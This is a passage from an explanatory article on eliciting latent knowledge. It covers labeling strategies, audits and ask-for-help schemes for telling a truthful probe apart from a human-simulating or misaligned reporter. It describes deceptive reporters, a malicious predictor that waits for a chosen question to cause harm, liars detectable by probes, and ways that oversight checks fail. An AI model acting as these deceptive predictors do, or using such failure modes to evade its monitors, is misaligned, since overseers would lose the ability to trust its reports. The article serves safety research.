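The simplest way to get correct labels here is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this example wrong, but one that simulates someone who checks all 100 flaws gets it right, even though it still misses tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

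AI assistants could teach the operator more physics. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person these assistants could produce. This fails if explaining a fact to people takes much more computation than learning to use it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

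A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the picture of the world that lets people make the best predictions, then have them use it to label examples. In the worst case, nothing in that picture corresponds to "diamond", so people cannot use it to say whether the diamond is there.

In the worst case, then, the direct translator and a simulator of the best available labelers disagree only on examples that no one can label, so no choice of anchors can separate them. Christiano and colleagues consider this case without predicting that it will occur in real models. They reject a strategy if they can think of even one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working as models improve. They then look for ways to make training favor the direct translator when both reporters fit the labels, such as penalizing complexity or computation time.

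### Sources of better labels

Except in the worst case, anchors can rule out many human simulators. A label from a better-informed source can rule out a simulator of less-informed people, but not a simulator of the source itself. The table gives an example for each of four sources.

| Source | Example of an anchor | A rival that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | "This program has a security flaw", labeled by the person who planted the flaw | What someone who knew about the flaw would say |
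| Experts | "Bulls are not enraged by the color red", labeled by a specialist in animal vision | What specialists would say |
| Later outcomes | "This drug trial will fail", labeled when the results come out | What someone who had read the results would say |
| Mechanical checking | "In a random group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday", labeled by a calculation | A labeling that is right about calculations and follows popular belief elsewhere |

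**Withheld information** can provide correct labels when labelings disagree because the ordinary labeler cannot see something. These labels can be perfect. In Jayabahu's experiments, for example, the secret bit is correct by construction, and labeling another trial takes almost no effort. Realistic cases take more work, because someone has to devise a deception that works on careful observers.

The labels are often certain in only one direction. A programmer who plants a flaw knows that the program is insecure, but one who plants nothing may have introduced a flaw by accident. This makes it hard to find anchors with the opposite label, which a good set also needs. Withholding information also does not help when the person setting up the example shares the misconception.

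Experts can label many popular misconceptions, including most of the 20 statements on which T and H differ. Their time is expensive, but the earlier formula for the information in a label, $1 - h(e)$, suggests that it is often worth paying for. An expert who is wrong 10% of the time on these statements provides up to 0.53 bits per label, while someone who is wrong 45% of the time provides 0.007 bits. The expert is therefore better value even if they charge up to about 73 times as much. A labeler who is wrong 80% of the time is a bad choice even if they work for free, unless the person using the labels knows the error rate.

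Different questions need different experts. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) treats this as choosing question-expert pairs, each with its own cost, within a total budget. Its aim is to fine-tune a language model, but the same setup would suit anchors if the pairs were chosen to maximize the expected information about the candidates.

Experts can also share a misconception. A panel of physicists in Darwin's time would have confirmed that the luminiferous aether transmits light. Ruling out a simulator of today's experts requires a statement that experts get wrong and a source that gives the correct label.

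Later events can provide correct labels even when everyone, experts included, is wrong. One reader of Burns's proposal suggested collecting scientific statements that are undecided now but likely to be settled soon. The main drawback is the wait. It's also important to record the candidates' answers before the event, because a model trained afterward may have read about it.

An outcome can be a correct label and still be weak evidence. If the best possible forecast gives an event a 70% chance, a candidate that makes this forecast will favor the wrong outcome 30% of the time. According to the earlier table, choosing between two candidates takes about nine labels at an effective error rate of 30%. And in cases like the vault, the record of the outcome may come from the camera that someone tampered with.

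**Mechanical checking.** A computer can easily check arithmetic, run a program on test inputs or verify a formal proof. It can also check the birthday statement, which, unlike the number comparisons discussed earlier, separates T from H because it is true (the probability is about 51% if birthdays are spread evenly over the year) and most people find it hard to believe. Mechanical checking works only for claims that someone can express formally, and that person may misunderstand the claim. It also gives no direct evidence about a candidate's answers on history or medicine.

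These sources cover different subjects, so anchors from several of them would rule out more rival labelings than anchors from only one. A person choosing anchors could score each statement by multiplying its expected information by the chance of finding a reliable source for it, then dividing by the effort needed to check it. A statement that a computer can check in a second would often score higher than the most disputed one.

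### A few good labels or many cheap ones

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies the trade-off between many cheap labels and fewer expensive, better ones, using yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. A small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, provided the cheap "weak" labels. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on correct ones. They counted a correct label as $1 and a weak label as $0.10.

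The table shows the best accuracy they reached within each budget, averaged over three tests.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

When the budget was too small to buy enough correct labels to train on, it was best to buy only weak ones. With a large budget, it was best to buy only correct ones. In between, the weak labels moved the model in roughly the right direction, and a smaller number of correct labels then improved it further.

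Mallen and Belrose also tried using the correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about after the weak stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and made no difference at the other budgets. Larger models seemed to need fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU, a broad academic exam, with ten correctly labeled examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted.

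These results do not justify using cheap labels to choose between T and H. Weak labels helped because they were mostly right and showed the model what the task was. On the statements where T and H differ, labels based on common belief are mostly wrong, so buying more of them adds evidence for H. Overall accuracy would hide this problem. Mallen and Belrose did not compare methods at accuracies above 99%, because their benchmarks were not reliable enough.

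Choosing examples with uncertain predictions would not fix this, because a model trained on labels that follow H would probably be confident about popular misconceptions. A stronger model can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it learns from, but *Trust Functions* (2026) describes recent theory in which it still learns their systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows it to correct them.

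In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) give more recent and realistic prices. They trained models to write replies and summaries that a judge would prefer. They estimated that an example with human preferences cost $1.30, and that one written and judged by language models cost one or two cents. Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human data caught up with synthetic data on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of three models. It did not catch up on summaries at any budget they tested.

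In Banerjee and colleagues' study, mixing human and synthetic data gave no advantage over using one kind alone. For summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, against 59% for the best result with human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Mallen and Belrose found that a combination was best at middle budgets, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies differed in setup. Mallen and Belrose trained on the weak labels first and the correct ones afterwards, and their expensive labels were correct by definition. Banerjee and colleagues used human preferences, and found that one widely used human dataset was much worse than another even after cleaning. They also measured success by the preference of a language model acting as judge, so their study provides little evidence about truth.

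Another way to save money is to spread a few good labels over a larger dataset. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe on 500 human preference labels and used it to label more data. This worked about as well as training directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of the original labels. In the running example, though, 500 randomly chosen statements would include only about ten on which T and H differ. A probe could get all ten wrong and still be 98% accurate on its training data, and it would then repeat those mistakes when labeling the rest of the dataset. These ten statements need the most careful labeling, however the other 490 are labeled.

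### Choosing without labels

Burns hoped to identify the right candidate without any labels. Suppose only two candidates remain, one for what a person would say and one for what the model "believes". Burns proposed telling them apart with questions that only a superhuman model can answer. A person would not know the answers, so the candidate that follows human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the other should be confident.

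One researcher objected that a human simulator could be confident and wrong, especially when people think they have all the relevant information but have missed something or been deceived. Burns answered that the person running the test can choose questions on which people have no opinion. The researcher agreed that this might work.

This answer deals with the objection if the questions are chosen well. The birthday statement would be a poor choice because people are confident that it is false. A question about whether two obscure molecules bind would be better, provided the model has learned the answer. If it hasn't, both candidates should give uncertain answers and the test is uninformative.

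A more practical problem is that the probes may be confident even about questions with no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on their mixture of math solutions and political opinions. Ideally, a method would give extreme scores to the math solutions, which are right or wrong, and middling scores to the political opinions. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the math, where about 50% means equal confidence on both. No method that was unsupervised or trained on easy labels reached 60%, though some ranked the math solutions well (AUROC above 0.8).

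This evidence is indirect, because people have opinions about politics, and a probe that follows one political side would be confident on political questions. Still, given this evidence, treating a probe's confidence as a sign of knowledge is risky, especially if the probe was trained with the CCS loss.

A human simulator could also give confident answers by guessing. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for ways to obtain the direct translator, describe such a case. One group of proposals compared two situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator should give the same answer in both, so the proposals rewarded reporters whose answers differ. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and answer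 as if it were real. Its answers would vary, and they would be confident even on questions that people can't answer, so it could also pass Burns's test.

Other proposals required small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a fake picture of the room, a little faster each time. At some speed the camera no longer catches the movement, and the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays the same. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change in the stored text but a large one in the world. This approach won a prize because it survived the counterexamples the center had already published. These failures, like those in the original report, are possible cases, and a test that fails in one could still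 work on many real models.

Burns's other tie-breaker is for a rival candidate that matches what a misaligned AI system would say. Suppose someone has this candidate and the truthful one but doesn't know which is which. The two disagree exactly where the misaligned system lies. Burns hypothesizes that lying has to be deliberate, so the simulated liar's internal representations should contain information about when it is lying. Someone could train a separate probe on each candidate's representations to predict where the two disagree. The candidate whose representations predict this better would be the liar.

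Burns presents this as a rough sketch. It requires separate representations for the two candidates, which may be hard to get if both are directions in the same activations. It also works only if the lie is deliberate, so it would not distinguish T from H. People who believe that bulls hate red are not lying, and a simulation of them need not represent that they are wrong.

Commenters on Burns's proposal also discussed how to use any correct labels that are available. One argued that adding labels to the training could only make an unsupervised method more likely to work, but that needing them to perform well would be a sign of overfitting. The commenter was unsure whether it was better to train for consistency and validate with labels, or to train on labels and validate with consistency. Burns agreed that labels are mostly useful for validation, and doubted that finding a supervised probe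 to be consistent as well would add much information.

Burns's doubt seems justified for T and H, because both pass the consistency tests. Labels are more useful for validation, but the same anchor cannot both choose a candidate and test it. If three labels rule out all but one of six candidates, the remaining candidate must match all three, so we can only find out that it is wrong by using a fourth label. Canavan and colleagues warn that without correct labels from the real task, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it is catastrophic. It would make sense to get the validation labels from a different source than the anchors, because if people who follow common belief supplied five of each, the anchors would select H and the validation labels would confirm it.

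## What the chosen labels leave undecided

Anchors can narrow down a list of candidate labelings, but they don't show that the intended labeling, T, is on the list. If the search missed T, correct anchors can still leave one candidate that matches all of them but isn't the intended labeling.

### Labelings that match only the anchors

Correct labels for $n$ of $m$ examples leave the other $m-n$ free, so $2^{m-n}$ labelings match the known labels. In the running example, ten anchors leave $2^{990}$ labelings. Any given non-anchor statement is true in exactly half of these, so without a further assumption the anchors provide no information about it.

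One of these labelings, *patched H*, gives every anchor its true label and follows popular belief everywhere else. If five of the ten anchors are statements that most people get wrong, those five eliminate H. Patched H still fits all ten anchors, but it is wrong on the other 15 statements where T and H differ.

A coherence test excludes some versions of patched H. If "Bulls are enraged by the color red" is an anchor, patched H marks it false. A version that also marks the negation false, as most people would, contradicts itself, but one that corrects both statements passes. Suppose the 20 disputed statements are ten misconceptions and their negations. If the anchors come from five of these pairs, each of the other five can follow T or H, so $2^5 = 32$ labelings pass and only one of them is T. Stricter logical rules could extend a correction to other claims about bulls, but not to unrelated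 claims, such as those about lightning.

Linearity helps if the probes read only a few directions. In the earlier example, where the model stores T and H along two perpendicular directions, all ten unpopular truths have the same activation. A probe that reads only those directions can't correct one of them without correcting all ten. But with thousands of dimensions and only 1,000 contrast pairs, a linear probe can produce almost any labeling, including patched H.

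The remaining option is to prefer simple labelings. Describing patched H takes a description of H plus a list of exceptions. There are about 8.3 trillion ways to choose five exceptions from 1,000 statements, so the list takes about 43 bits. If each labeling's weight is proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, T outweighs patched H as long as T's description is less than 43 bits longer than H's. A sixth exception adds about seven bits. But if the five anchors are all about physics, "truth in physics and popular belief elsewhere" also fits them and may be much shorter to describe than patched H. This is another reason to take anchors from several subjects.

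Simplicity can also favor the wrong labeling. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a parable about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its photos stood in sunshine and all the American ones under clouds, and the network had learned to measure brightness. The paper also repeats a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had made microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier identified the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

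*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that simplicity will become a worse assumption as models improve. It claims that simple representations contain internal conflicts, so optimizing a model for coherence pushes it towards complex representations that probes can't learn. The extreme case is a pseudorandom function, which no efficient learner can distinguish from noise even on average inputs. The paper cites cases of covert misbehavior after training as consistent with this trend, but they don't show that truth is becoming harder to read from activations, so the argument is still mostly theoretical.

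### Contradicting every candidate

If the labels are correct and contradict every candidate, the intended labeling was not on the list. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) includes this check in an algorithm that resembles the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule. The algorithm answers a question if all the remaining candidates agree. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know" and uses the correct answer to eliminate candidates.

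With true-or-false answers, however, the list cannot become empty in this way. The algorithm requests an answer only when some candidates give "true" and others "false", so the correct answer always matches at least one of them.

In one of Li, Littman and Walsh's examples, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever they are in the group, unless a peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Suppose there are actually two peacemakers. Every candidate pair is then wrong, but the algorithm can still settle on the instigator and just one of the peacemakers. It then predicts fights that the other peacemaker prevents, and it never requests another label.

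To catch a missing candidate, someone therefore has to label some statements on which the remaining candidates agree. These labels can't help choose among the candidates, but they can eliminate all of them. Fixing the anchors in advance can also eliminate them all. In the running example, an expert who labels three statements at once can return eight sequences of labels. Six match a candidate, and the other two contradict all six candidates.

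If labels can be wrong, a single contradiction is weak evidence against a candidate labeling. With an error rate of 5%, the correct candidate would disagree with three or more of ten labels only about 1% of the time. If the best candidate disagrees with three, the intended labeling is probably not among the candidates. Labelers who share a misconception would produce the same pattern, so it makes sense to recheck those three labels before drawing that conclusion.

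### Asking for a counterexample

In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) study a more direct way to find out that a candidate is missing. Their learner can make two kinds of request. LABEL returns the label of an example the learner picks. SEARCH takes the set of remaining candidates and returns a labeled example that they all get wrong, or reports that there is none. They imagine SEARCH being answered by someone like the editor of a hate-speech filter, who notices an obvious case that the filter let through.

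Suppose the list in the running example contains only H, S and their reverses. An anchor on which T, H and S agree rules out the reverses, leaving H and S. SEARCH then has to return one of the ten statements that both get wrong. Finding one by random labeling would take about 90 labels on average, but someone who knows about popular misconceptions may think of one immediately.

Beygelzimer and colleagues' algorithm, LARCH, uses a series of increasingly complex families of candidates, each containing the one before. For probes, these could be the probes that read one principal component, then two, then three. It starts with the simplest family and repeats these steps:

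1. Use SEARCH to look for an example that every remaining candidate in the current family gets wrong.
2. If there is one, move to the simplest family with a candidate that fits all the labels so far.
3. If there is none, stop if the allowed error is already at the target, and otherwise halve it.
4. Apply the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner rule until it reaches the allowed error.

If family $k^*$ contains a perfect candidate and the target error is $\epsilon$, LARCH needs at most $k^* + \log_2(1/\epsilon)$ searches. For $k^* = 3$ and an error of about 0.1%, this is 13. Ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, the number of ordinary labels is at most of order

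$$\left(k^* + \log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)\,\theta\, d\,\log^2\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of family $k^*$ and $\theta$ is the largest disagreement coefficient that arises along the way.

The searches help mainly by reducing $\theta$. Suppose the true examples form one interval between 0 and 1. A learner that can only request labels may need on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels just to find the interval. If the simplest family contains only the labeling that marks everything false, the first search returns a point inside the interval. This reduces $\theta$ from at least the order of $1/\epsilon$ to at most 4, and binary search can then find each end.

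SEARCH can also replace LABEL when some candidate is perfect. A learner can find out whether a statement is true by asking SEARCH for a single counterexample to all the candidates that mark it true. If the statement is true, the perfect candidate is among them, so no such counterexample exists. If it is false, the statement itself is one.

These guarantees depend on a search for counterexamples that never fails. A person who finds none may not have looked hard enough, or may share the mistake. When looking for counterexamples to H, someone who believes that bulls hate red will never offer that claim. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that the labels of counterexamples are right, because people can choose cases that are beyond question. This is reasonable for hate speech, but people also feel certain about many popular misconceptions.

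The person searching also needs to know what the candidates have in common. Taylor and colleagues suggest that people may need candidates that are easier to understand when the systems are more complex. With probes, a computer could at least list the statements that all the candidates label true with the most confidence, so an expert can look for a false one.

For cases where searching is expensive, Beygelzimer and colleagues give a version that searches once for every $\tau$ labels, where $\tau$ is the cost of a search divided by the cost of a label. If a search costs as much as 20 labels, this version searches once every 20 labels, so it spends about the same amount on each.

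### Random audits

Random labels can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. By the earlier formula for random labeling, a candidate that is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the pool gets $n$ random statements right with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so after $n$ correct answers in a row, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$.

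| Random labels, all matching the candidate | Upper bound on its error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Detecting the 2% difference between H and T therefore takes about 150 labels again, but now the rival doesn't have to be on a list. With five corrections, patched H is wrong on 1.5% of the pool, which takes about 200 labels to detect.

An audit needs labels as reliable as the anchors. It measures errors only on the kinds of statements in the pool, so a candidate that is wrong on a rare kind of statement can pass an audit of thousands of ordinary ones.

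### Why accuracy on the anchors is misleading

The anchors are unsuitable as the audit, even though they are already labeled, because they are deliberately unrepresentative of the pool. H is 98% accurate on the pool and 0% accurate on the 20 disputed statements, so if half the anchors come from those 20, it scores 50% on the anchors. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, point out that testing a model on the examples it is least certain about usually overestimates its error for the same reason.

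*Importance weighting*, the correction that Model Picker uses, gives less weight to examples that the method was more likely to choose. If the method can choose the same example more than once, the right weight is $1/(Nq)$, where $N$ is the size of the pool and $q$ is the probability of choosing that example.

Suppose each label has a 50% chance of coming from the 20 disputed statements and otherwise comes from the other 980. Each disputed statement has $q = 0.5/20 = 0.025$ and a weight of 0.04, and each of the others has a weight of 1.96. H is wrong on half the labels, and each error counts as 0.04, so its estimated error rate is $0.5 \times 0.04 = 2\%$, which is correct.

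Usually nobody labels the same example twice, so the probabilities change after each choice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for this case. Suppose the method had probability $q_m$ of choosing the $m$th example. A uniformly random choice among the $N-m+1$ examples still unlabeled would have picked it with probability $1/(N-m+1)$. Let $r_m$ be this second probability divided by the first. With $M$ labels in total, the example's weight is

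$$\frac{(N-M)\,r_m + (M-m)}{N-m}$$

If every remaining example is equally likely to be chosen, or if $M = N$, all the weights are 1. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) reports that, in experiments with 1,000 trials each, estimates were biased without these weights and had an average error of about zero with them.

Random sampling is also unbiased. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the benefit of choosing examples and then weighting them therefore has to come from lower variance. In the example above, ten weighted labels estimate H's error rate about as precisely as 490 random ones. But choosing examples this well requires knowing where H is likely to be wrong, and nobody knows this for an unlisted labeling.

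No weight can correct for examples that had no chance of being chosen. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth show that the estimate omits those examples' contribution to the error. Suppose all the anchors come from the disagreement set, and every candidate is also wrong on 30 statements outside it, in a pool of 1,000. The weighted estimate of each candidate's error rate will be too low by three percentage points on average, however many anchors there are.

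Their remedy is to choose uniformly at random with some small probability and use the preferred method the rest of the time. With a 10% chance of a random choice, a statement the preferred method would never select has $q = 0.0001$ and a weight of about 10. The estimate is then correct on average, but it may still miss the problem. Among 100 labels, about ten are random, and the chance that at least one of them falls in a given 2% of the pool is about 18%.

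Weighting also doesn't remove the bias that comes from using the same labels to choose a candidate and to test it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth assume that the choice of classifier doesn't depend on the labels. This assumption matters because Patched H matches every anchor, so its weighted error is zero.

### Candidates that agree until an error would matter

A low error rate on the pool doesn't help much if the errors fall on the most important questions. Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, an open problem posed by Paul Christiano, describes a system that predicts how a particular person would answer 100,000 questions a day. The person has time to answer only one of them, and a single bad prediction ruins the day.

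In Christiano's example, checking a random question each day could allow a million bad days. If the system has an explicit list of candidates and at least one in 1,000 of them is good enough, checking the most disputed question limits the number of bad days to 1,000. Christiano doubts that any method can do better in the worst case, where many equally plausible candidates each make one error of their own.

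Jessica Taylor, in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, points out a danger in looking for disputed questions. One candidate might be malicious and disagree with the others on a strange question so that someone puts it to the person, with harmful results. Taylor proposes waiting for questions to arrive naturally:

1. When a question arrives, get an answer from each predictor that has scored well so far.
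2. If the answers are similar, give the shared answer.
3. If they differ significantly, ask the person, give their answer and update the scores.

A bad predictor can then match a good one until a particular question comes up, but it can't make that question come up. The first time the two disagree significantly, the system asks for help instead of making an error. If T and H are the only candidates in the running example, the system answers without help until it reaches one of the 20 disputed statements, and one correct label then eliminates H. Patched H could remain a candidate for longer, but the system would ask for help at the first disputed statement that the patches had not corrected.

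The person may be unavailable when the predictors disagree. Taylor suggests predicting which questions will come up and asking the person early about the disputed ones, using a weak search that doesn't inspect the predictors' internals to find them. A stronger search could give a malicious predictor more influence over what the person sees. In the comments on Taylor's scheme, Christiano agreed that it could work even when one answer depends on a large tree of other questions, but called creating problematic examples in advance "tricky and pretty subtle".

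Taylor's predictors imitate a person, so that person's answer is correct by definition. If the target is the truth, the system needs one of the better sources of labels when the predictors disagree, and some of these, such as later outcomes, may not be available in time.

### How often the system has to ask

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove guarantees for a similar method. Their system imitates a *demonstrator*, whose choices can be random, and gives each model of the demonstrator a weight based on the demonstrator's past choices. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability.

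For example, suppose two models remain, and they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to "true". The system answers "true" with probability 0.6, answers "false" with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

If the correct model starts with weight $w$, it always stays among the models kept with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. If $\theta_t$ is now the probability of asking at step $t$ and $A$ is the number of possible actions, then

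$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

A finite sum means that the system asks less and less often, although it may never stop. The bound is too loose to use for planning. With six equally weighted candidates, two possible answers and a 99% chance of keeping the right candidate, it is about 67 billion, whereas six error-free, deterministic candidates need at most five questions.

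The method did much better in a simulation where Cohen and colleagues had it imitate a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It used 531,441 possible models of the agent, which included the true one by design. Over 20 runs, it made an average of 487 requests for help in 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation. No client ever quit because of bad recommendations.

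Commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing this work, Christiano described a case with $N$ candidates and $N$ potentially catastrophic decisions where the method has to ask often. All the bad candidates recommend the same catastrophic action on one decision, and a single bad candidate disagrees with the rest on each of the others. Nobody knows in advance which decision is dangerous, so the system has to ask about all $N$. A coauthor of the work agreed but thought such cases unrealistic, because most wrong candidates would make mistakes early and the first few questions would eliminate many at once.

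Vanessa Kosoy sketched a way to need fewer questions when the models are deterministic. Suppose the malicious candidates have a total weight of at most $\epsilon$, and the correct one has a weight of at least $\delta$. The system discards candidates below $\delta$. It then answers without help if all the remaining candidates agree or if one answer leads by more than $\epsilon$, since the malicious candidates can't have produced that lead by themselves. Otherwise it asks. At first, each question removes about half the remaining weight, and later each removes at least one candidate, so the total is roughly

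$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, this is about 20 questions. Christiano accepted the argument but thought $\epsilon/\delta$ could be $2^{100}$ or more. Kosoy was more optimistic. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either number, so the sketch mainly shows which quantity matters.

Another approach is to ask for help with unfamiliar questions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, a system that asks at a declining rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also prove that such a system can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor if the mentor's behavior belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning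 Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the system acts by itself when its situation is close to one it has asked about, and asks otherwise.

Similarity is a risky guide to truth because statements that differ by one word can have opposite labels, as "Bulls are enraged by the color red" and its negation do. The method would need a distance measure that places such statements far apart, and finding one may be as hard as finding T.

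### If no candidate is right

All these guarantees assume that the system's candidates include a good one. Cohen and colleagues call this one of the main weaknesses of their results, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) adds that the assumption fails when the environment contains other agents at least as powerful as the learner. According to Taylor and colleagues, one version of the "I don't know" approach that relaxes the assumption may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear candidates.

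If T is missing and H is the only candidate left, Taylor's scheme never triggers a request for help, because there is no other candidate to conflict with H. Random checks would eventually reveal the problem. If the system checks 1% of its answers and H is wrong on 2% of statements, it will find the first mistake after about 5,000 statements on average, by which time H will have given about 100 wrong answers. If a candidate makes only one mistake, on the question that matters most, these checks have a 1% chance of catching it.
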